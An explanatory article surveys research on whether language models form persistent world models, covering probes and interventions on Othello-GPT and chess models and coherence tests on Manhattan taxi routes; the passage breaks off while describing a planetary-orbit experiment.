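# Do Large Language Models Build Coherent World Models? Testing for Persistent State in Generated Stories

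## What is a world model, and what would count as having one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of a situation that a system can update as events occur and use to predict what follows. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers disagree about whether this training also gives them a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Fiction is a good test because the facts of a story change from scene to scene, and each new scene has to be consistent with facts that may have last been mentioned many pages earlier.

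### How a language model takes in a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. As the computer scientist Yann LeCun tells James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), this is feasible because a language has a finite number of words. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, using text in which nobody has labeled what is true.

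Most current models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called its activations, which every layer updates by drawing on the activations of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's activations to compute the probabilities for the next token. Later words cannot revise the activations of earlier ones, as Dokme and Heck point out in *Lost with a Map* (2026). If line ten of a story says that a key has gone, the activations for the word "key" in line one stay the same.

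The context window is the longest stretch of text that a model can process at once. A plain language model has no other memory of the story it is generating. Once a sentence drops out of the window, it can no longer affect what comes next unless something copies its content back in.

### The state of a very short story

Anna opens a small box. It holds a key and nothing else. She takes the key and goes out into the garden.

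The box is now empty, though the reader has to infer this. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used a similar story with a chest instead of a box. They noted that in a coherent continuation, the character can use the key or do something unrelated, but she can't take an apple out of the chest.

The state of a situation is everything that is true of it at one moment and affects what can happen next. Before Anna takes the key, it is in the box; afterwards, she has it and the box is empty. A state transition is the change from one state to the next, caused by an action or event. Persistent state is the set of facts that stay true until an event in the text changes them, whether or not anyone mentions them again. The box stays empty throughout the garden scene. If Anna's brother opens it three chapters later and finds a key, the story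 needs an explanation.

Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards for its actions) write the same ideas as probabilities. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard form. Without a term that Zhu adds for the environment, it reads:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)  and  oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ)

The next state, sₜ₊₁, depends on the present state and the action aₜ. The observation oₜ also depends on the state but may reveal only part of it, and the rest is hidden state. A reader's observations are sentences. "She takes the key" is an observation. The fact that the box is now empty is hidden state, which the reader has to infer from this sentence and the one before it.

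Some facts can't be inferred from the text, such as whether the key opens the garden gate. Li, Nye and Andreas borrow a concept from linguistics for such cases called the information state, which is the set of all situations that fit the text so far. A statement is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. After Anna's three sentences, "the box is empty" is true, "the box contains the key" is false, and "the key opens the gate" is unknown. A computer game would already store whether the key opens the gate, but in a story that a language model is making up, there is no answer until a sentence settles it, and from then on the answer has to persist.

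### Where the idea comes from

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Cognitive scientists and early AI researchers took up the idea, and the AI researchers built their models by hand. In the late 1960s, a program named SHRDLU could use a small model of a tabletop to answer whether a pyramid can support a block. Nobody managed to extend such models to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they could learn an approximation of their surroundings without a programmer having to write it.

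Two traditions now use the term with different emphases. Psychologists who study reading speak of a situation model, a reader's mental representation of what a text describes, and emphasize people, things and their properties. Reinforcement learning researchers emphasize transitions, so their world model predicts what an action will lead to. For a story, the two nearly coincide. In *Language Models as World Models*, a talk for MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), Jacob Andreas pairs the terms, speaking of "world models or situation models." A situation model of Anna's story lists Anna, the box and the key. It is also a world model if events update it and it limits what can come next.

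Researchers still differ widely in what they require of a world model. Zhu accepts any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *From Masks to Worlds*, reserve the phrase "true world model" for systems that generate a world, respond to actions in real time and have a persistent memory. A language model could easily meet Zhu's definition but not theirs, even if everyone agreed about how the model works.

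### Four claims that need separate tests

"This language model has a world model" can mean at least four things:

1. The state is readable: someone who inspects the activations can recover it.
2. The state is used: what the model writes depends on it.
3. The answers are coherent: everything the model says about the story fits one consistent world.
4. The state is carried forward: the model keeps an up-to-date version as the text proceeds, and does not have to work it out again when a question comes.

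To find out whether a state is readable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a given fact from the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, state the condition exactly. Let W be the world, α the process that turns the world into text, f₁ the part of the network that turns the text into activations, and φ the act of looking at the world and noting the fact. The activations contain a model of the fact if some simple function g satisfies

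g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W).

Reading the activations should give the same answer as looking in the box, though in practice a good approximation is enough. It matters more that the function is simple, because a powerful probe could work out the answer itself from activations that merely copied the text. Kenneth Li and colleagues therefore add two conditions. No equally simple function should be able to get the answer directly from the input, because then the network would have learned nothing significant. It should also be impossible for such a function to get the answer from the output, because then the task itself would have forced the network to represent the fact.

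Even a sound probe result doesn't show that the model uses the fact. One half of a network's activations might encode what is in the box while all later computation uses only the other half. An intervention tests for this by deliberately changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Kenneth Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. A similar experiment on Anna's story would change the model's internal record of the box from "empty" to "holds a key", then check whether someone in the next scene takes a key out of it.

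A failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, because the model may still use the fact correctly. Dokme and Heck studied eight models, among them Llama-70B and Qwen-7B, on conversations in which a customer asks an assistant for something and then changes a detail. Probes at the words where the customer had stated the old and new details were about 87 to 90 percent accurate for the old and 89 to 94 percent for the new, where guessing would give 50. At the point where the model was about to act, a probe for which detail now applied scored only 48 to 58 percent. But in a related test on matched pairs of dialogues, Llama-70B chose the right detail in both dialogues in 72 percent of the pairs, and Qwen-7B did so in 3 percent. On the items the probe got wrong, Mistral-24B and the two largest models were still right about four times in five.

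The outdated detail also still influenced the models. When Dokme and Heck blocked the models' access to it, their preferences shifted a little under half as much as when the detail was current. This is a concern for story generation because the sentence that puts the key in the box stays in the context window after Anna has left with the key.

Coherence is a property of a model's behaviour, so researchers can test it without examining the model's internals. A single right answer is weak evidence of it. If a model's output states that the box is empty, the model should not generate a continuation in which the brother finds the key there, and its answer to a question about Anna's pockets should place the key with her. But behaviour alone doesn't show how the model produces its answers. Kenneth Li and colleagues observe that a tic-tac-toe program could look up every sequence of moves in a table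 and never be wrong, yet few people would say that it models the game. High accuracy doesn't guarantee coherence either. Quanta Magazine describes a network that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers closed 1 percent of the streets.

A model might update its record of the box when Anna takes the key, or it might do nothing until someone asks about the box and then collect the relevant sentences. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models such as CodeLlama-13B do the latter. Collecting sentences on demand may work just as well while the whole story fits in the context window, though every answer depends on finding all the relevant sentences again. It fails once the sentence about the key has left the window.

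### Who asserts what

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known argument that prediction requires modelling the world in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality", he said, meaning the reality that produced the token. He argued that text has statistical patterns because people have thoughts and feelings and act in certain ways, so a network has to find what lies behind the patterns to compress them. Elsewhere, in a passage that Mitchell quotes, he called what the network learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world.

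This asserts that a model uses the state, and implies that the state is somewhere in its activations, though perhaps not in a form that a simple probe can read. It does not assert that the model carries the state forward. Sutskever was more guarded about coherence than his reputation suggests. When asked what might explain a disappointing economic impact by 2030, he answered "reliability". By November 2025 he was discussing with Patel why people generalise better than models.

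Predicting well doesn't strictly require a world model, since the tic-tac-toe table predicts perfectly without understanding anything. Sutskever could reply that no table could hold every story, so a network has to compress. That seems right, but a large collection of rough local rules is also a form of compression, and those rules need not describe one consistent world.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation about memory. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025), he defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities, and said that language models lack them. His main example was chess. A model can play the opening from memory because the same openings recur in its training text, but by the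 middle of the game there are too many possible positions to memorise, and the model makes illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 also made illegal moves, and xAI's Grok 3 overlooked a completed row in tic-tac-toe.

Marcus thus denies coherence, and because his definition requires persistence and updating, he also denies that models carry the state forward. He concedes a little on readability, calling the board that researchers recovered from Othello-GPT, a small network trained on Othello moves, the only solid result of its kind he has seen. But he expects a model's encoding of facts to become less reliable as the facts grow more numerous and complex, and he thinks readable facts prove little. In another essay, he argues that the number of hits a search engine returns may correlate with physical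 reality without giving the search engine a model of physics that could guide a household robot.

His examples are evidence against coherence in the models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about what those models represent internally. A model that makes an illegal move may have no record of the board, or it may have one and fail to use it. Dokme and Heck found failures of both kinds in their dialogues.

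In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun defines a world model as something that takes the present state and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A system with such a model can plan by searching for actions that lead to its goal. He says a "pure" language model does no such search, though he allows that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and select among them. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that almost no current agentic systems, meaning programs that take actions in the world, can predict the outcomes of their actions. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes a stronger version, that language models are "completely incapable" of this. LeCun makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. He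 has a stake in the matter, since his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative, and Gamble's firm is one of its investors.

So LeCun denies that language models use a representation of the state to predict what actions lead to. He does not address whether a probe could read the state. His case is weaker for stories than for robots, because much of it rests on the difficulty of predicting raw video, where most of the detail is unpredictable. He grants that for language this is "not too much of a problem". Stories can also require less planning: predicting that a box is empty after Anna takes the only thing in it requires one transition and no search.

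Mitchell is the most careful of the four about what kind of model is in question. She was unimpressed by the first Othello-GPT study because its probes were powerful enough to have computed the board state themselves. She changed her mind when simple linear probes also succeeded and interventions on the board representation changed the network's moves. She now accepts that the board state can be read from that network and that the network uses it. She questions whether the representation is abstract or a "bag of heuristics", one research group's term for many narrow rules that usually give the right result and sometimes contradict one another. Mitchell (2025) concluded in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, published in February, that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models. She expects such heuristics to fail in unfamiliar situations, which amounts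 to a doubt about coherence. She takes no position on whether models carry the state forward.

Mitchell also recommends asking which questions a supposed model can answer, and borrows a scale from Andreas. The scale rises from a look-up table to a map, then to an orrery (a mechanical model that shows how the planets move), and finally to a simulator that captures causes. A look-up table could return a stored answer to "What was in the box?" A map of Anna's story would show where the key is now. An orrery could also show where it will be if she puts it back. Only a simulator could predict whether the key would still turn if the box had stood in the rain all winter. Mitchell places the ability to track who is doing what in a story at about the level of the orrery, and knew of little evidence that language models had passed that level.

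## Do models trained only on game moves represent the board?

Unlike a story, which readers can interpret differently, a legal list of chess or Othello moves leads to exactly one board position. The list doesn't show that position. Researchers can therefore train a language model on moves alone, look for the board in its activations, and compare what they find with the correct position, which a short program can compute. According to *Chess-World-Model* (2026), Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues introduced chess as a test of this kind. The best-known experiments use Othello, a simpler game.

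Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript records only where each new disc lands, for example "D3", and leaves out the colour changes, much as Anna's story leaves out that the box is now empty.

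### Training Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in the training indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time. The rate was 93 percent for an untrained copy and 5.17 percent for a version trained on only about 140,000 human championship games.

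To test whether the network had memorised the games, the team trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

These figures cover only the network's top-ranked move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1 percent by move 58. A program that sampled moves from these probabilities, as in ordinary text generation, would then make an illegal move about one time in fourteen.

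### Reading the board

To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. If x is the list of 512 activations that the network has computed at the latest move, a linear probe has the form

p(x) = softmax(Wx).

The table of numbers W turns the activations into three scores, for black, white and empty, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training the probe means adjusting W until its answers match the true board. A nonlinear probe adds a step:

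p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows the probe to combine activations in more complicated ways before it answers.

The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 percent even at the best layer, while the nonlinear probes got it down to 1.7 percent. Nonlinear probes on an untrained network were wrong 26 percent of the time, so training must have put something useful into the activations. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe might still have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the activations.

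The team also sorted squares by how long ago they had last changed. Medium-sized probes were less accurate on squares that had changed very recently or very long ago than on those in between. The team attributed this to a delay in updating and to forgetting. A model must avoid both problems to keep a story's facts consistent.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues chose a square, say E6, and changed the activations until the probe reported a black disc there instead of a white one. If B′ is the edited board and L measures how far the probe's answer is from B′, each step of the edit is

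x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

The derivative shows which small change to the activations would bring the probe's output closer to B′, and α sets the size of the step. The team repeated the edit at successive layers because later layers also use activations from before the edit and partly undo it.

The list of moves stayed the same, so any change in the predictions had to come from the edit. If N moves were legal on the edited board, the team took the network's N most probable moves and counted both the illegal ones among them and the legal ones that were missing. Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the team did not edit the activations.

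They then did the same with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is the strongest result in the study because the network could not have stored the right continuations for boards that no training game could produce, so it had to get the moves from something that worked like a board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved the worry about powerful probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by color. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75 percent for a linear probe using black and white.

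The labels matter because the players alternate. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so finding a disc's colour requires knowing both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe can only add up evidence, and no sum of these two facts gives the right colour in all four combinations. The first team's linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict black or white, while the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours".

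The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's owner left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. A linear probe has little capacity to compute the board itself, so these results largely establish that the board can be read from Othello-GPT's activations and that the network uses it.

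Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. A person would apply those flips to the previous board and repeat this after every move. A transformer would need about one layer per move to do the same, or 60 layers for a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. Instead of carrying the board forward, it has to reconstruct the position at each move from the list of moves and from partial results in its earlier layers.

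### Chess, human players and larger models

Random games differ from most text because people write with purposes and produce only a small part of what they could have written. According to *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on an Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that there had been too few human games. He trained two models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, written out one character at a time.

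The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Memorization could not explain this, since all 100 of the games Karvonen sampled from it differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. A linear probe, choosing among 13 possibilities for each square, identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained network.

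For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted its representation from the model's activations. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41 percent to 92 percent. Some of the new moves put another piece on the vacated square, which is legal only if the square is empty, so the edit did more than discourage the model from moving the original piece. In Karvonen's example, the edit also blurred the model's record of other pawns.

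Karvonen's models also represented the players' skill. A probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. The larger model won 17 percent of its games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish when they started from positions reached by random moves. It won 43 percent when Karvonen added the "strong player" direction to its activations. This fits Sutskever's argument that predicting text well means modelling the people who produced it.

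General-purpose language models also seem to represent chess positions, though less is known about how. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover features of a position from ordinary Qwen and Mistral models without further training. The Mistral probes were much less accurate than the Qwen probes but still well above chance.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained three small language models (GPT-2, Bart and T5) and four larger ones (Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. After training on championship games, error rates were 3.3 to 13.7 percent for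 one move and 21.9 to 37.2 percent for two. Earlier training on ordinary language usually made the models worse at Othello.

Yuan and Søgaard regard their study as the most solid evidence so far that such models learn the board, but their main evidence is weaker than the error rates suggest. Instead of using probes, they measured how well one model's activations could be mapped onto another's. The similarity scores range from 69 to 97 percent, although they report "up to 99% accuracy" in the abstract. More importantly, this procedure compares the models only with one another and not with the true board, and models can resemble each other because they share the same mistakes. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games each, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves 24 to 38 percent of the time.

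### When the board is readable but the move is illegal

The most serious challenge to the chess results comes from Balogh and Jelasity's *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They trained 24 chess models and had each one play against an adversary that made only legal moves but chose those most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The adversary succeeded against every model. Models trained on Lichess games did best, but the adversary still beat them into an illegal move in about 39 percent of games that started from familiar openings and 86 percent of games that started after 60 random moves. Yet in ordinary test games, at least 99.75 percent of the moves made by the models trained on the largest datasets were legal.

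Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary designed to confuse the board probe, but it was much less effective. When it did cause the standard Lichess model to make an illegal move, that move would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe only 19 percent of the time. In the other cases, the activations contained enough information about the board to rule the move out, but the model still made it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board decoded by the probe plays no causal role in predicting moves.

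That conclusion is probably too strong. Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes at the last layer, while Karvonen's were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. A model could use its representation of the board in the middle layers and leave a copy in the last layer that no longer affects anything. Karvonen's edits are direct evidence that this representation influences moves, and the newer study does not repeat them. But Balogh and Jelasity do show that the influence is unreliable and fails more often the further a game departs from the training data.

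Othello-GPT can also find legal moves without its full board representation. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the network sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, and that this happens more often as the game goes on. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left. The network still uses its board representation late in the game, because editing it continued to change the moves as expected.

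### Can a set of local rules be a world model?

Edits show that a network uses its board representation, but not how it computes it. In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Karvonen and Can Rager argued that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a term Mitchell later borrowed, in which each rule concerns only a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not depend on who held B4 and C4 before the move, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules must then outweigh it.

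Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5 this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing these neurons with their trees left the network's moves mostly legal, while removing the neurons caused a sharp drop in legal moves. But the rules explain only part of the mechanism. When the team switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a move legal, the probability of that move fell below a tenth of its original value in only 29 percent of cases. For a comparison pattern, the figure was 9 percent.

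Whether this means that Othello-GPT has no world model depends on what the rules are about. Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant when they contained a ruler, which has nothing to do with the lesion. The rule about A4, however, concerns the discs themselves, and its result goes into a representation of the board that the rest of the network uses. Othello's official rules are also local, since whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through one square. And an eight-layer network that cannot replay a game move by move can hardly avoid applying many rules in parallel.

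Two studies from 2026 suggest that a network's representation of the board is more than a by-product of the game's rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's board in the second game almost as well as a probe trained on that game, so the network was using largely the same board representation for both. When the researchers kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares, the two games' representations matched almost exactly after a rotation.

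Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the board is a list of unrelated facts, one per square. They built a probe from one vector r for each square, one vector f for each condition (mine, yours or empty) and a matrix B computed from the activations. The score for square s being in condition c is

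rₛᵀ B f_c.

The new probe uses the same three condition vectors for all 64 squares. It was 99 percent accurate, edits based on it left almost no errors, and the square vectors formed a surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. The compression is modest, though. An ordinary linear probe needs only two independent directions per square, or 128 in total, because the three probabilities add up to one. Lee and colleagues used a version of the new probe for their edits that needs 104.

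A set of local rules can therefore be a world model, provided that the rules together produce the right board and the network uses it. Their quality depends on how many situations they cover. Othello-GPT's rules cover openings missing from its training data and boards that no game can reach, much more than a memorised list could. The rules in the chess models have larger gaps, which an adversary finds quickly. Training on human games may contribute to gaps in Othello as well. Cao and colleagues, summarising work by Keyon Vafa and others, note that an Othello model trained on championship games can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it.

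### What board games lack

In Othello, the moves always determine whether each square is empty, black or white. In a story, many facts stay open, such as what Anna's key unlocks. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends this line of research to poker, which is closer to a story because players cannot see each other's cards. But those cards have already been dealt, whereas a story's open facts may not have been decided yet.

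A game also has a fixed list of things to keep track of. Researchers could train 64 probes in advance because every game uses the same 64 squares. A story can introduce a brother, a second box or a forged key at any point, and the model has to connect each new object with its properties. Experiments on how models track objects in ordinary text have mostly used small worlds, such as a few boxes and their contents.

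The connection between text and world is also looser in stories than in Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "bridge principles" for the conventions that link Othello tokens to the board. Each token names one square, and a fixed rule turns the moves into a position. Every token therefore changes the board, while most words in a story don't change anything in its world. Some sentences report a lie, a dream or a memory, so "the key was in the box" may not be true of the present scene. Othello-GPT also had 20 million games from which to learn a single world. For a new story, a language model can use general knowledge about keys and boxes, but it has to get the facts about this key and this box from the story itself.

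## Can a model predict well without a coherent model of the world?

Editing Othello-GPT's board representation showed that the network uses it, but did not show whether everything the network produces fits one consistent board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed two coherence tests based only on which continuations a model allows. The tests apply to any world that a finite automaton can describe.

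### A box as a finite automaton

A finite automaton has a finite list of states, a starting state and a table that shows which words can come next in each state and which state each word leads to. We can describe Anna's box as a finite automaton if we add a lid and limit stories about it to four words: "open", "shut", "take" and "put". In the starting state, the box is shut with the key inside.

| State | open | shut | take | put |
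|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shut, key inside | B | – | – | – |
| B: open, key inside | – | A | C | – |
| C: open, empty | – | D | – | B |
| D: shut, empty | C | – | – | – |

A dash marks a word that cannot come next. The story "open take shut" passes through B and C and ends in D.

Researchers often check whether a model's most probable next word is valid. Here that check doesn't test whether the model tracks the key, because "open" is the only valid word in both A and D. A program that produces "open" when the lid is shut and "shut" when it is open would get a perfect score without keeping any record of the key.

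Vafa and colleagues give a larger example, a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If each of the seven columns has 1,000 spaces, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. They also prove that a model has recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the right next words after every possible history, but a model that is only almost exactly right may not have recovered it.

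Vafa and colleagues address this by testing longer continuations. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two states of an automaton without redundant states, at least one continuation is possible from one but not the other, though it may be many words long. For example, "open take" distinguishes A from D because it is possible only if the key is in the box. A coherent model must therefore allow the same continuations after histories that lead to the same state, which Vafa and colleagues call compression, and different continuations after histories that lead to different states, which they call distinction.

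To measure this, take two histories. Let W₁ and W₂ be the continuations that are really possible after each, and M₁ and M₂ the continuations that the model allows. A language model gives every word some probability, so "allows" means that each word's probability is above a threshold, such as 1 percent. B is the set of shortest continuations that are possible after the first history and not the second, meaning those that remain possible after both until their last word. Bₘ is the same set according to the model. Then

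recall = |B ∩ (M₁ \ M₂)| / |B|  and  precision = |Bₘ ∩ (W₁ \ W₂)| / |Bₘ|,

where W₁ \ W₂ means "in W₁ but not in W₂". Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Suppose a model handles the box correctly until the lid has shut twice, and from then on allows both "take" and "put" whenever the box is open. We can test distinction by comparing "open shut", which ends in A, with "open take shut", which ends in D. Among continuations of up to four words, B contains "open take" and "open shut open take". The model correctly allows "open take" only after the first history. But "open shut open take" shuts the lid a second time, so the model allows it after both histories. It therefore captures one of the two differences, and recall is 1/2. The only distinction the model draws is "open take", which is correct, so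 precision is 1.

The compression test compares pairs of histories such as "open shut open take shut" and "open take shut". Both end in D, so there is no real difference between them. But the lid has shut twice in the first history, and the model allows "open take" only after that history. Bₘ has one member, which is false, so precision is 0. If the model had allowed the same continuations after both, Bₘ would have been empty and the pair would have scored 1. The compression score is the average over many such pairs.

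A model can pass one test and fail the other. The program that only opens and shuts the lid always scores 1 for compression, because it treats equal states the same way, but its recall for A and D is 0.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on lists of directions, each with a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, one from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks. On new pairs of endpoints, between 96 and 99 percent of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

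| Training routes | Valid next turns | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models do well on the next-turn check and the probe, but the two trained on shortest routes fail both new tests. Their predictions of where a taxi can go from an intersection depend on how it got there. The model trained on random walks tells different states apart almost perfectly, but about half the time it fails to treat identical states the same way.

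The team then tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when nothing else could explain a route. Even for the random-walks model, the map had streets labeled northwest that run east, and streets that would need flyovers. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the team added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to Manhattan.

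To see whether this affects performance, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1 percent chance of a random replacement at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-routes model fell from 99 to 69 percent. It fell to 66 percent when the replacement was the legal turn the model rated least likely. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa describing this as closing 1 percent of the streets, with a drop to 67 percent. Since a route has many turns, a 1 percent chance at each turn forces a detour on far more than 1 percent of routes.

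Popular accounts also tend to treat different models as one. The well-known picture of an impossible Manhattan comes from the random-walks model, which produced valid routes 99 percent of the time when 1 percent of its turns were detours, and 74 percent of the time when three quarters were random. A model can therefore be incoherent by the compression test and still handle detours well. The models that collapsed were those that also failed to tell states apart.

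Some of the incoherence came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. It scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 percent of its routes remained valid under the heaviest detours. The variety of the data also seems to matter. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, small GPT-2 models trained on random exploration of a grid developed a map-like representation, while those trained on goal-directed paths used a different method. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed both tests and one trained on championship games failed them. Fiction isn't written at random either, so training on it may also fail to produce a coherent world model.

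### What law do the planets follow?

A model could also be coherent on its own task and useless for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested what a trained network learns from a few examples of a new task. A few examples never determine a rule, so any learner has to prefer some rules over others. This preference is called its inductive bias, and their method, the inductive bias probe, tests for it. A network that has learned a world model should prefer rules that depend on the state of that world.

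For Anna's box, the probe would assign each of the four states a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a small set of labeled histories. It would then ask for the labels of new histories, and repeat the process with fresh random labels. Two scores summarize the answers:

- respecting state: how often two histories that end in the same state get the same label;
- distinguishing state: how often two histories that end in different states get different labels.

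The published scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, just as a model might confuse a full box with an empty one while the lid is shut. Yet it had clearly learned something about the board. When the team trained both networks to identify which color had more discs, the one already trained on games was right 96 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. A model can therefore score low on the probe and still have useful knowledge of the state.

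The main experiment used planets. The team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

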